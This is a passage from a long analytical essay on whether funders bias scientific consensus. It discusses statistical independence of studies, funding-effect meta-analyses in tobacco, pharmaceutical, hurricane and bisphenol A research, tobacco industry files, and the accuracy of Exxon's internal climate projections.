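Under the same formula, a fifty-first study from the same group raises the effective number by less than 0.01, while an equally precise study with unrelated errors raises it by 1, from 4.6 to 5.6, if the reader weights it properly. A single confirmation from a hostile funder can therefore be stronger evidence than dozens from friendly ones.

Nobody knows $r$ for a scientific consensus. Researchers can measure it for AI models by giving them questions with known answers and checking whether they get the same ones wrong, but climate scientists and toxicologists work on questions without known answers to check against. Since $r$ can't be inferred from the agreement alone, a critic who thinks it is high has to identify a common cause of the errors, and a shared funder is only one possible cause.

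### When agreement indicates knowledge

The philosopher of science Boaz Miller approached the same problem without mathematics. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), he argued that people who can't judge the evidence themselves may rely on a consensus when knowledge is the best explanation of it. He gave three conditions for this, all matters of degree.

The researchers must share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their main terms, or their agreement may be only verbal. Miller's example is a 1994 United Nations conference on population. According to one scholar, its final document left terms such as "family planning" open to different readings. The consensus must also rest on varied lines of evidence that seem to agree, and the researchers must be socially diverse, which includes having different financial ties.

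Miller argues that varied evidence is not enough to show that a consensus is based on knowledge. In Miller's imagined case, researchers agree that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and their view is supported by population studies, chemical analysis and other work with no obvious flaw in common. Then it turns out that tobacco companies paid, directly or indirectly, for all of it. The evidence looks as varied as before, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the agreement. Diversity among researchers and funders also guards against biases that nobody has thought of, much as randomising a trial balances causes that nobody has measured.

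Different biases can still point in the same direction. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, though bacteria cause most of them. Miller lists several separate reasons why the mistake lasted. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory in 1954, and its supporters had much lower standing. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies were selling antacids that patients had to keep taking, and had little reason to look for a one-time cure. Money probably helped preserve this consensus, but removing the money might not have ended it.

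Miller's call for varied evidence seems to conflict with Holman and Bruner's result that diverse methods give a funder something to exploit. Beyermann (2025) argues in *Bending pharmaceutical science* that drug regulation limits industry's influence by limiting that diversity. But a funder can exploit different methods only if they give different answers. If the long and short rat studies had both found harm 60% of the time, the manufacturer could have kept doubling the number of short studies without changing the overall figure. Agreement across methods is therefore good evidence against selection, as long as the comparison includes the methods that lost their funding.

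### What the simulations prove

The simulations prove that selection is possible. Holman and Bruner's result shows that a field can be biased even if none of its scientists are, which refutes one possible defence of industry research. The simulations don't show how often selection happens or how large its effects are, because the modellers chose the number of scientists, the size of the grants and the spread of methods.

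Researchers disagree about how much more one can conclude from these models. Weatherall and colleagues accept that modelling alone can't establish what happened with tobacco, but they think that their model and the historical record together give strong reasons to believe that the industry's strategy delayed regulation. In *Exploring Scientific Inquiry via Agent-Based Modeling*, Šešelja regards most models of this kind as theoretical abstractions that are mainly useful for exploration. Šešelja argues elsewhere that highly idealised models typically represent only logical possibilities when first proposed. In the tobacco case, most of the support for the conclusion about delayed regulation seems to come from the historical record.

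Selection is possible whether or not a consensus is sound, so the possibility alone is almost no evidence either way. To apply the model to climate science, a critic would need to name a method of estimating warming that gave much lower figures, and show that it declined because agencies stopped paying for it. Holman and Bruner could do this for the heart drugs, where the neglected method was counting deaths. When researchers finally used that method in a large trial, it gave the opposite answer.

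## Comparing studies by who paid for them

Researchers can test whether money has shifted a field by collecting the studies on one question, sorting them by funder and counting how often each group reached the conclusion its funder wanted. They have published hundreds of these comparisons in medicine since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Others have applied the method to soft drinks, meat and genetically modified crops.

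### How the comparison works

Researchers first set their search rules, so that they can't pick the studies that suit them. People who don't know who funded each study then classify its conclusion, and someone records the funder separately.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) gives a small example. The drug company Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and paid for a series of trials comparing it with Prozac, its rival Eli Lilly's drug.

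| Who paid | Effexor did better | Effexor did not do better |
|---|---|---|
| Wyeth alone | 12 trials | 2 trials |
| Others | 1 trial | 2 trials |

The odds that Effexor came out ahead were 12 to 2 when Wyeth paid and 1 to 2 when it didn't, so the odds ratio is

$$\frac{12/2}{1/2} = 12.$$

Effexor won 86% of Wyeth's trials and 33% of the others. The second group had only three trials, so the difference could easily be luck. If the 13 wins had fallen at random among the 17 trials, the three that Wyeth didn't pay for would have contained at most one win about 12% of the time. Larger collections of studies reduce the role of luck and let researchers adjust for other differences between the groups, such as the year or quality of the studies.

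### Reviews of second-hand smoke

The gap in conclusions between industry-funded and other work was much wider for tobacco. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) identified 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors rated each article's quality without knowing who had written it or what the study was testing. The assessors and one of the two researchers also classified the articles' conclusions.

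Of the 106 reviews, 39 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Authors with tobacco industry ties wrote 29 of those 39, or 74%. Authors counted as having ties if they were known to have taken industry money or joined industry-sponsored activities.

Barnes and Bero found that industry ties predicted whether a review found no harm, even after adjusting for its quality, peer review, topic and year, none of which predicted the conclusion. The odds ratio for industry ties was 88.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5. The interval is very wide, but even its lower end is a very large effect.

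A BMJ news item, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, reported this as "88 times more likely", which is arithmetically impossible. Authors without industry ties wrote at most 77 of the reviews, and 10 of those found no harm, a rate of at least 13%. Even a rate of 100% among authors with ties would be less than eight times as high.

All these authors reviewed published research on the same subject, so the gap probably came mostly from which studies they included and how they weighed them. We can't tell from the comparison whether the tobacco companies changed some authors' minds or hired people who already doubted the danger. Readers at the time could rarely have compared the articles by funding themselves, because about three quarters of the articles did not disclose it.

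### Drug trials, and the problem of unlike comparisons

The gap is smaller in medical trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored drug and device studies with others. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials in total.

| Measure | Company-sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
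|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favoured the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |

These are relative risks, so if half of independent studies favoured a product, about 64% of company-sponsored ones would have favourable results and 67% favourable conclusions. The last row suggests that some of the gap arises when researchers write up their results. Standard checks of trial quality did not explain the gap. Company-sponsored trials were better at blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to planning trials, still cites the 1.34 figure.

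Cochrane concluded that sponsorship "leads to" favourable results, but confounding means these comparisons can't establish that sponsorship is the cause. Oostrom found a sign of bias in companies' choice of weaker drugs as comparators, but also found that companies test more effective drugs, which does not suggest bias.

A better method compares trials of the same treatment for the same condition. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues did this with 2,725 trials in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (2023). They divided the odds ratio from company-funded trials by the one from similar trials with other funding, so a value below 1 means the company-funded trials made the treatment look better. The overall value was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06, which is compatible with funding having no effect.

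Nejstgaard and colleagues' average combined research with different results. The ratio was 1.06 in research based only on whether a company paid, and 0.88, an exaggeration of 12%, in research based on whether the company was in a position to influence the trial. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance but asked for confirmation because it did not match earlier findings. The result fits the idea that a funder's control over a study matters more than the money itself.

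*Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, describes a larger project, still under way, with a database of 4,936 trials. A preliminary analysis of about a fifth of them gave a ratio of 0.90, with an interval from 0.84 to 0.96, so company funding may have a modest overall effect after all. Cochrane Denmark's *Annual Report 2025* gave 2026 as the date of the main publication.

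Oostrom's own study controlled for the drugs even more strictly, by comparing trials that tested exactly the same combination of antidepressants or antipsychotics but had different sponsors. A drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved. The trials were similar in length, dosage and patients, and most of the gap disappeared when Oostrom included unpublished trials. Companies' trials had mostly looked fair, but those in which their drug did badly were less likely to appear in a journal. The sponsorship effect was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials before starting them.

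The funding effect in drug trials seems to be real, but it is much smaller than the one in tobacco reviews, and requiring trials to be registered can reduce it.

Researchers can sometimes run a more practical test by leaving out the suspect studies and seeing whether the answer changes. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, another Cochrane review, removed every study with tobacco or vaping industry funding and reached the same conclusions, so any bias in those studies wasn't producing them.

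These comparisons require enough studies from each kind of funder. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no association between industry money and results in cardiovascular trials, but industry had funded 88% of them, which left too few others for a useful comparison. In climate science, industry-funded studies are the scarce ones, because governments pay for most of the research.

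### Eighty-two papers on hurricanes

Weinkle, Glover and colleagues (2026) applied this method to climate research in *Conflicts of Interest, Funding Support, and Author Affiliation in Peer-Reviewed Research*. They collected 82 papers, published between 1994 and 2023, on how climate change is related to the physical characteristics of hurricanes. They looked for links between each paper's conclusions or recommendations and its authors' funding, employers and disclosed conflicts of interest.

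None of the 331 authors had disclosed a conflict of interest, so half of the planned comparison was impossible because there was no conflicted group to compare with the rest.

In a draft circulated before publication, however, papers with funding from non-governmental organisations (NGOs) were more likely to find a link between climate change and hurricanes. The Western Journal's *Rigged*, a hostile commentary on climate science, seized on this result. It also claimed that conflicts of interest were "positively correlated with alarmism", a correlation that cannot be calculated from a sample with no disclosed conflicts.

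Weinkle and colleagues dropped the NGO analysis during peer review. Weinkle explains in *Let's talk about conflicts of interest in climate change research* that only nine papers in the sample had NGO funding, and seven of those shared an author. If that author tends to find a link regardless of who pays, the pattern will appear to be due to NGO funding. The nine papers were therefore closer to three independent observations than to nine. Weinkle had earlier told the US Senate that conflicts of interest among climate researchers, advocacy groups and the financial industry had entrenched implausible emissions scenarios, so the NGO result would have suited an argument Weinkle was already making.

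The published version reports two predictors of finding a link: publication in 2016 or later, and the journal's impact factor, which measures how often other papers cite its articles. Neither is about who funded the study. Publication in 2016 or later had an odds ratio of 17.2, so if half of the earlier papers had found a link, about 95% of the later ones would have. Each extra point of impact factor multiplied the odds by 1.08, so ten points would roughly double them.

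The evidence for a link was growing, so later papers would find more links even if nobody's incentives had changed, though a critic could read the first result as a sign of growing pressure to find one. Sobel and Emanuel (2025) describe a decade of research documenting that hurricanes now reach their greatest strength farther from the equator, as theory and most models predict. In comments on RealClimate (2025), a climate science website, Emanuel lists heavier hurricane rainfall among the trends that scientists predicted and then observed. The impact factor result could mean that prominent journals prefer striking findings, much as medical journals published the more flattering drug trials, or that they attract better studies. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

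The only association with funding or employment was that papers whose first author worked for a government were more likely to make a policy recommendation (odds ratio 5.44, p = 0.03). If there were no real association, chance would produce one at least this strong about 3% of the time. This is weak evidence when a team tests several possible predictors, and it concerns what authors advised rather than what they found.

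Weinkle's work documents missing conflict-of-interest disclosures in hurricane research, which insurers and financial firms use heavily. Weinkle says it does not analyse the strength of the claims that climate change is affecting hurricanes. The draft noted that in other fields, such as bioscience, between 17% and 33% of authors disclose conflicts. One referee objected that climate scientists have fewer conflicts than clinical researchers. Weinkle agreed but doubted that the number was zero, and blamed the missing disclosures on unclear rules and weak leadership in scientific societies rather than malice. That complaint seems fair. Without the disclosures, nobody yet knows whether hurricane researchers with industry ties reach different conclusions from those without.

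### Bisphenol A and the meaning of a gap

Most of the evidence on funding effects comes from clinical research, and *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that people know less about industry money in basic science. One example from the laboratory is the dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans that can imitate the hormone oestrogen. Government-funded scientists who gave low doses to animals nearly always reported effects, while company-funded scientists almost never did.

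The two groups of studies differed in their methods as well as their funding, so the difference in results is not enough to show that the companies had bought theirs. Company-funded laboratories mostly followed standard regulatory protocols, which use many animals and look for established signs of poisoning. University laboratories often used fewer animals and looked for subtler changes, for example in the brain or breast tissue. Critics of the company studies said that some had used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen. Critics of the university studies said that small experiments measuring many things will find some effects by chance, and that journals prefer to publish experiments that find effects.

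US government agencies set up a joint programme, CLARITY-BPA, to resolve this. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran a large rat study under regulatory rules, and university scientists examined animals or tissue from the same experiment without knowing which dose each rat had received. Because both sides were now studying the same animals and doses, they might have been expected to agree.

The FDA concluded that the study supported the safety of the chemical's existing uses, but several of the university scientists concluded that it showed harm at the lowest dose. Part of the disagreement was over effects that appeared at a low dose but not at higher ones. Regulators usually attribute such effects to chance, since a poison should do more damage as the dose rises. Many hormone researchers expect them, because the body can respond to a small amount of a hormone and stop responding to a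 large amount. The government funded both halves of the programme, so the source of funding could not explain the disagreement.

A little algebra shows why even a huge gap leaves the main question open. Let $t$ be the share of studies that would find harm if no funder had any influence. Suppose government funding shifts that share by $b_g$ and company funding shifts it by $b_c$. The gap between the two groups is then

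$$(t + b_g) - (t + b_c) = b_g - b_c.$$

The true share $t$ has cancelled out. Suppose 90% of government-funded studies find harm and 10% of company-funded ones do. The 80-point gap could mean that the companies pushed their figure down from 90%, that the government's scientists pushed theirs up from 10%, or that each side moved 40 points from a true figure of 50%. Similarly, the odds ratio of 88 for passive smoking would have been just as large if the researchers without tobacco ties had been the biased ones. There are good reasons to think they weren't, including that they had no obvious shared stake in the result, but those reasons come from outside the comparison.

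By the same algebra, finding no gap does not rule out bias. If every funder pushes results in the same direction by the same amount, $b_g - b_c$ is zero even though the whole field can be wrong. People who distrust government-funded climate science believe roughly this has happened, and sorting papers by which public agency paid for them could not show whether that belief is right.

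## What company files showed: tobacco and Exxon

Comparing studies by funder can show that two groups of studies disagree, but not which group the money influenced. A company's private papers can help answer that, because its staff wrote down what they believed without expecting outsiders to read it. Lawsuits, leaks and journalists have made public tens of millions of pages from the American tobacco companies and a much smaller set from Exxon, which became ExxonMobil in 1999.

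### The Frank Statement

On January 4, 1954, most of the big American cigarette companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers," in more than 400 newspapers. Several studies had just linked smoking to lung cancer, and painting cigarette tar on mice had caused tumours. The companies replied that nobody had proved the link and that they believed their products were "not injurious to health." They promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health," under a scientist of national standing and an advisory board with no stake in the industry.

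To do this, they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. John Hill, who ran a large public relations firm, did much to shape the plan. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded the chief executives that it was better to support science than to shun it, and the strategy was to amplify the sceptics, partly by funding research. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* records that Robert Hockett, the committee's associate scientific director, had previously been scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation.

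### Ordinary grants and special projects

Over more than four decades, the council gave hundreds of millions of dollars to researchers, many of them good scientists at leading universities. Its advisory board of outside scientists reviewed ordinary applications much as a government agency would. The first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a distinguished geneticist who thought heredity played a large part in cancer. Under Little and his successors, much of the money went to genetics, immunology, viruses and the basic biology of cells.

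Most of this work was sound, but most of it had little to do with the question in the advertisement. When K. Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed the council's grantees in 1989, nearly all who replied thought smoking caused serious disease, but only a small minority said their own projects examined smoking's effects on health. The council had funded these scientists without changing their minds, and it could still cite their work as proof that the industry was looking for answers.

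From the mid-1960s, company lawyers helped choose the "special projects", which the advisory board did not review. The lawyers wanted results and expert witnesses they could use in court and before Congress. One recipient was Hans Selye, the physiologist who popularized the idea of stress and could speak about it as a cause of heart disease. Another was the statistician Theodor Sterling, who argued that studies of smokers had neglected hazards at work. In a 1978 memo about a meeting with an industry lawyer, a Philip Morris research manager noted that the council had acted as a "front" for these projects.

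The council also paid for some research under contract, which gave it more control than a grant did. In the early 1970s Freddy Homburger exposed hamsters to cigarette smoke and found cancer of the larynx. He later testified that council representatives pressed for a milder word than "cancer" in the published paper and threatened to end the funding.

Homburger's case is the kind of interference people usually mean when they say a company bought science. The ordinary grants probably helped the companies more. Stress, heredity and dust at work do affect health, so an honest paper about any of them was useful to an industry that wanted people to think lung cancer had many possible causes. O'Connor and Freeborn call this industrial distraction. It is also hard to detect by sorting studies by funder. A comparison of papers on whether smoking causes cancer would leave out most of the work the council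 paid for, because most of that work never addressed smoking.

### What company scientists wrote privately

In February 1953, eleven months before the Frank Statement, the chemist Claude Teague reviewed the published research for his employer, R.J. Reynolds. He concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a connection between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured the United States and Canada and talked to company researchers, academics and advisers to the industry's research committee. They reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer, at least as a necessary link in a chain of events. Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, wrote in 1962 that the evidence against cigarette smoke was "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant."

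These are findings against interest, meaning results that the author or funder had reason not to want. Teague and Rodgman were paid from cigarette sales and had nothing to gain from government health grants. Their memos add little new evidence about smoking's effect on the lungs, because they had mostly read the same published studies as everyone else. But the memos show that well-informed people with a strong reason to find a flaw in those studies had not found one.

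Anyone who searches tens of millions of pages can find a few damaging sentences, and the people who made these memos famous were mostly suing the companies or campaigning against them. The memos are therefore stronger evidence after a trial in which the companies could show a judge the rest of the record.

### How the files came out, and what Judge Kessler found

The first large batch of tobacco files leaked in 1994, when an anonymous sender mailed several thousand pages from Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Minnesota then sued the industry, and by the time the case settled in 1998 the companies had handed over tens of millions of pages. These included papers they had tried to withhold as confidential legal advice, a protection that does not cover communications made to further a fraud. Later that year the companies reached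 the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, which closed the Council for Tobacco Research.

Under that agreement, the companies had to put their documents on public websites, which researchers still search alongside university archives. For *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship*, a study of Philip Morris's dealings with a research institute in Bangkok, researchers first searched for broad terms and the names of known consultants, then used what they found to choose new search terms.

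Searches of company files can uncover influence that isn't visible in a published paper. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* combined about 500 company documents with the published tables of a study of exposure to second-hand smoke. It argued that the same measurements lead to different conclusions when places are separated by smoking policy, so the choice of analysis could matter even if no measurements were faked.

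The federal government sued the companies in 1999 under a civil racketeering law, which covers organised fraud. After a non-jury trial of about nine months, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in August 2006 in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages. She found that they had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking, the addictiveness of nicotine and the risks of second-hand smoke. She also found that they had used the research council to make the scientific question still seem open, and that lawyers had steered the special projects. An appeals court upheld the main findings in 2009.

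Documents prove that money distorted the public debate about smoking, but it did not produce a scientific consensus that smoking was safe. The industry funded research for decades while doctors and epidemiologists, relying on other funders, became steadily surer that cigarettes caused cancer. A critic who thinks climate scientists reached their conclusion for money needs the equivalent of the Kessler record, with grant-makers or scientists privately admitting that the evidence was poor. The best-known private files on climate come from Exxon, and they show that the company's own scientists largely accepted the evidence for warming.

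### Exxon's forecasts

Exxon began a research programme on carbon dioxide in the late 1970s. It first measured the gas aboard an oil tanker, then turned to computer modelling in 1981. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Confirmed Global Warming Consensus in 1982 with In-House Climate Models* describes the team: Andrew Callegari, a former mathematics professor; Brian Flannery, an astronomer from Harvard; and Martin Hoffert of New York University, who joined as a consultant.

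In 1982 Roger Cohen, who ran one of Exxon's laboratories, summed up the company's climate research in a letter to headquarters. He wrote that scientists had reached a clear consensus that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 3.0°C, give or take 1.5°C, and that Exxon's results agreed.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked how accurate the company's forecasts were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by company scientists for any that gave both a series of future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels behind it. They found seven internal memos and five published papers, dated 1977 to 2003. These 12 documents contained 16 projections, because some gave separate versions for high, medium and low emissions. Supran and colleagues compared each projection with measured temperatures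 from its publication until 2019, or until the projection ended.

| | All 16 projections Exxon scientists reported | The 12 from Exxon's own models | 18 academic and government projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average warming per decade | 0.20 ± 0.04°C | | 0.19 ± 0.03°C |
| Average skill, temperature over time | 67% | 72% | 69% |
| Average skill, adjusted for greenhouse forcing | 67% | 75% | 69% |

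The last column comes from *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, who devised the test for models published between 1970 and 2007. Their comparison ends in 2017, so the columns do not cover exactly the same years.

The best-known result is that 63 to 83% of Exxon's projections were accurate, depending on how one counts them. Ten of the 16 projections (63%) agreed with the later warming. If one counts each graph or table once, instead of counting its high and low versions separately, ten of 12 (83%) agreed.

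A forecast "agreed" if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between it and the measured trend included zero. A vague forecast passes this test more easily than a precise one. Exxon's scientists drew only three graphs without uncertainty bars, and the two that failed were among them. The average trends and skill scores are therefore better evidence than the percentage of forecasts that agreed.

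### How the scoring works

The skill score compares a forecast's error with the error of someone who had forecast no change at all. With one temperature record, a projected trend $p$ and a measured trend $o$, it comes to

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{|p - o|}{|o|}.$$

If the world warms by 0.20°C per decade, a forecast of 0.20°C scores 100%, and forecasts of 0.16°C and 0.24°C both score 80%. A forecast of no warming scores zero. A forecast of 0.50°C scores minus 50%, because its error is larger than that of a forecast of no warming. Supran and colleagues used five temperature records and reported the median score for each projection.

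A forecast can miss for two quite different reasons. The model may get the climate's response wrong, or it may get the response right but assume the wrong future emissions, which depend on economies and politics. To separate them, Hausfather and colleagues divided the change in temperature by the change in forcing. Forcing is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap, measured in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. They multiplied the answer by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

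$$\text{implied response} = 3.7 \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}.$$

The result is the warming that goes with a doubling, and researchers can compare the model's figure with the one from measurements. When a model gives only carbon dioxide levels, they estimate the forcing as

$$\Delta F = 5.35 \times \ln\frac{C_{\text{later}}}{C_{\text{start}}}.$$

James Hansen's 1988 forecast at NASA illustrates the effect of the adjustment. His middle scenario overestimated warming by about 54%, which gives a skill score of roughly 46% (the published median is 48%). But forcing in that scenario rose 27% faster than it actually did. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model overestimated the climate's response to forcing by about 21%, and its adjusted score was 79%.

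After the same adjustment, 12 of Exxon's 16 projections agreed with measurements, or nine of the 12 graphs and tables. Both come to 75%.

### One Exxon projection, worked through

Exxon's most widely reproduced graph comes from a briefing that the company sent to its managers in November 1982, with instructions to keep it inside Exxon. It shows carbon dioxide and temperature rising through the twenty-first century. Gizmodo compared it with conditions in 2019, when carbon dioxide stood at 415 parts per million and the world had warmed by about 1°C, and judged the prediction "pretty damn good." The graph is the only one of the 16 that Exxon's scientists seem to have produced entirely by themselves.

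Its skill score for temperature over time is 82%, so it missed the measured trend by about 18%. After the adjustment, its score falls to 37%.

According to Supran and colleagues, the graph implies that 600 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide would make the world 1.3°C warmer than 450 ppm would.

1. The forcing between those two levels is 5.35 × ln(600/450), or 1.54 watts per square metre.
2. The implied response to a doubling is 3.7 × 1.3/1.54, or about 3.1°C.
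3. A score of 37% means an error of 63%. If the model's figure was too high by that much, the measured one is 3.1/1.63, or about 1.9°C. (If it was too low by that much, the measured figure would be above 8°C, which is far too high.)
4. The model therefore made the climate respond about 1.6 times too strongly, but still got the warming right to within a fifth. To do that, its forcing must have risen only about half to three quarters as fast as the real forcing did.

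These figures are approximate because the published scores are medians over several records, but they still show that two errors partly cancelled each other out. Hausfather and colleagues found the same two errors in several academic models from the 1970s. Those models assumed that the air warms at once, with no delay from the oceans, and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide. The text of Exxon's briefing also assumes that the climate adjusts instantly.

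The model that Flannery and Hoffert published in 1985 did include the slow warming of the oceans. Its middle scenario scored 99% before the adjustment and 89% after it. Its high-emissions scenario scored only 28% before, because emissions did not rise that fast, but 92% after. This model was better than the one behind the 1982 graph, probably in part because of the academic collaborator.

### Why this counts against the charge

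Exxon sold oil, and its managers knew that reducing the greenhouse effect would mean burning less of it. No federal grant paid Exxon's staff to write confidential memos for its executives. If academic scientists had been exaggerating the warming to win grants, Exxon's modellers would have been well placed to notice, and could have expected their employer to welcome the finding.

Exxon's scientists did examine one promising argument for lower warming. Reginald Newell, a respected scientist at MIT, had proposed that extra heat at the equator would mostly evaporate water instead of raising temperatures. He and a colleague estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by less than 1°C. Exxon's team put the mechanism into a simple climate model and found that it did limit warming at the equator, but that the polar regions warmed more to compensate. The global average stayed within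 the consensus range.

This episode is better evidence than the accuracy of the forecasts, because a team that wanted to please its employer could have stopped at the equator.

In his letter, Cohen instead wrote that the research was "in accord with the scientific consensus" and argued that Exxon had an ethical duty to let its scientists publish.

Company scientists also agreed with outsiders about when human-caused warming would stand out from natural variation. They estimated the date in ten internal reports and one published paper from 1979 to 1985, and their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence.

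A 1988 internal memo recommended that Exxon publicly "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 2015 Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million would differ from those of 450, because the models were "not that good." *Exxon Mobil publicly denied global warming for years but quietly predicted it* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) pointed out that Exxon's own 1982 modelling had given a figure. As with tobacco, the company's private statements were closer to the scientific consensus than its public ones.

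### How independent were the numbers?

The 16 projections amount to far fewer than 16 separate confirmations. Four came from third parties and were reproduced by Exxon's scientists. Of the other 12, Exxon produced one alone and 11 with academic co-authors. Seven of those 11 came from the model that Flannery built with Hoffert, and four from a later model built with other academics. The 12 therefore came from three in-house models, only one of which was Exxon's alone. That model's projection had one of the two lowest scores of the 12 after the adjustment for forcing.

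The co-authors were not neutral either. Hoffert told Inside Climate News that he was already deeply worried about carbon dioxide when Exxon approached him. The US Energy Department published his 1985 chapter with Flannery, who was the only industry author among the volume's 15. The 1982 briefing also drew on published models. Its best estimate of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was 1.3 to 3.1°C, according to Climate Files' *1982 Memo to Exxon Management about CO2 Greenhouse Effect*. That range overlaps heavily with the one the Charney panel gave three years earlier.

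Exxon's files are much better evidence against fraud than against selection or herding. The company's modellers would probably have noticed if academics had been faking results. But the modellers came from universities and worked with academics, so if the whole field had adopted flawed methods, they might well have done the same.

Exxon had reasons to want accurate climate research as well as findings that played down warming. Edward Garvey, who joined the company's carbon dioxide programme in 1978, told Congress that Exxon wanted to earn a "place at the table" when scientists and policy makers discussed the problem (Garvey (2019)). That required credible research. An oil company also plans decades ahead, and a wrong private forecast could cost it money. So in its internal memos, the company mainly had an interest in being right. The memos are still useful evidence, because a funder that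 wants accuracy is a good check on funders that critics suspect of wanting alarm.

Exxon's seven internal memos also cannot settle arguments about later research. They date from 1977 to 1985, before the large federal climate budgets of the 1990s. They support the basic estimate of warming, which is hard to blame on grants because it came before those budgets, but they do not address later claims about storms, crops or economic damage.

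Two of Exxon's early researchers later changed sides. Flannery became the company's chief scientist and a prominent critic of the IPCC. Cohen wrote in 2008 that he had been "well convinced" by the case for human-caused warming while at Exxon, but had found it "flimsy" on closer inspection. He accepted the consensus while an oil company was paying him and rejected it afterwards, which does not fit the view that scientists simply believe what their employers want. A critic may still take these reversals as a sign that the early agreement was shallow.

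### Following the money behind the Exxon study

The question of who paid for climate research also applies to the study of Exxon. Supran had a grant from the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity run by descendants of the founder of Standard Oil, Exxon's predecessor. When the fund announced in 2016 that it would sell its fossil fuel investments, it publicly condemned ExxonMobil's conduct on climate. Supran and Oreskes had briefed lawyers and helped write court submissions in climate lawsuits without pay, and both had supported campaigns for institutions to sell fossil fuel shares. Oreskes had also been a paid consultant to Sher Edling, a law firm that has sued ExxonMobil, though according to the study the firm played no part in it.

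All this appears in the paper and is a good reason to check the work, much of which is easy to check. The original documents are in public archives, including ExxonMobil's website, and the researchers published their code and the numbers they read off the graphs. They took their main test from Hausfather and colleagues, who had no dedicated funding and had already applied it to other models. The company's experts could easily demonstrate any error in a trend or a skill score.

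Funding could more easily have influenced the framing. The researchers chose to lead with "63 to 83%" and to count projections that Exxon copied from others in the same total as those it made. The conclusion that the company "worked to deny" what it knew involves a judgment about motives, which skill scores don't measure. The archive may also be incomplete, since the researchers could only analyse documents that had become public. An unreleased memo with a much lower forecast would change the evidence about what Exxon believed, though not the existing scores.

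### ExxonMobil's reply and the lawsuits

When the study came out in January 2023, a company spokesman said that people who talk about how "Exxon knew" reach the wrong conclusions. The company's lawyers had made the argument in more detail in 2020, when they asked a Massachusetts court to dismiss the state attorney general's case. *Affidavit of Justin Anderson*, by one of those lawyers, lists passages that the attorney general left out when quoting the early memos.

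Some of these passages do change the impression. The 1982 briefing said that there was "no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming," that serious problems were unlikely before the late twenty-first century, and that large changes in energy use would be premature. A 1980 memo reported a workshop's view that society could adapt. A summer intern wrote one alarming study. Exxon's scientists expected substantial warming, but not all of them expected a catastrophe, and the phrase "Exxon knew" doesn't convey that distinction.

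Anderson's quotations are selective too. The affidavit quotes Cohen's 1982 letter as saying that the consensus "is not unanimous" and that a few scientists had proposed mechanisms that might reduce the warming. It leaves out the next part, where Cohen explains that Exxon had tested the most serious of those mechanisms and still agreed with the consensus. The affidavit also quotes Cohen's 1981 guess that the effects in 2030 would be "well short of catastrophic." In the same memo, Cohen warned that this wording might be too reassuring, because the effects after 2030 could well be catastrophic for much of the world's population.

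In the passages about uncertainty, company scientists discuss the same doubts as academics and arrive at a similar range, so the passages do not support the claim that grants produced the consensus. Supran and colleagues put the uncertainty in Exxon's projections at ±21%, compared with ±16% for independent ones, and neither range included zero warming.

The courts have not settled the legal significance of what Exxon knew. In 2019 a New York judge cleared ExxonMobil of misleading investors about how it accounted for the future costs of climate rules, but that question was narrower than whether it misled the public about science. Patrick Parenteau, an emeritus professor at Vermont Law and Graduate School, told Fortune (2023) that the study of Exxon's forecasts was "a stick of dynamite" that would strengthen the other cases.

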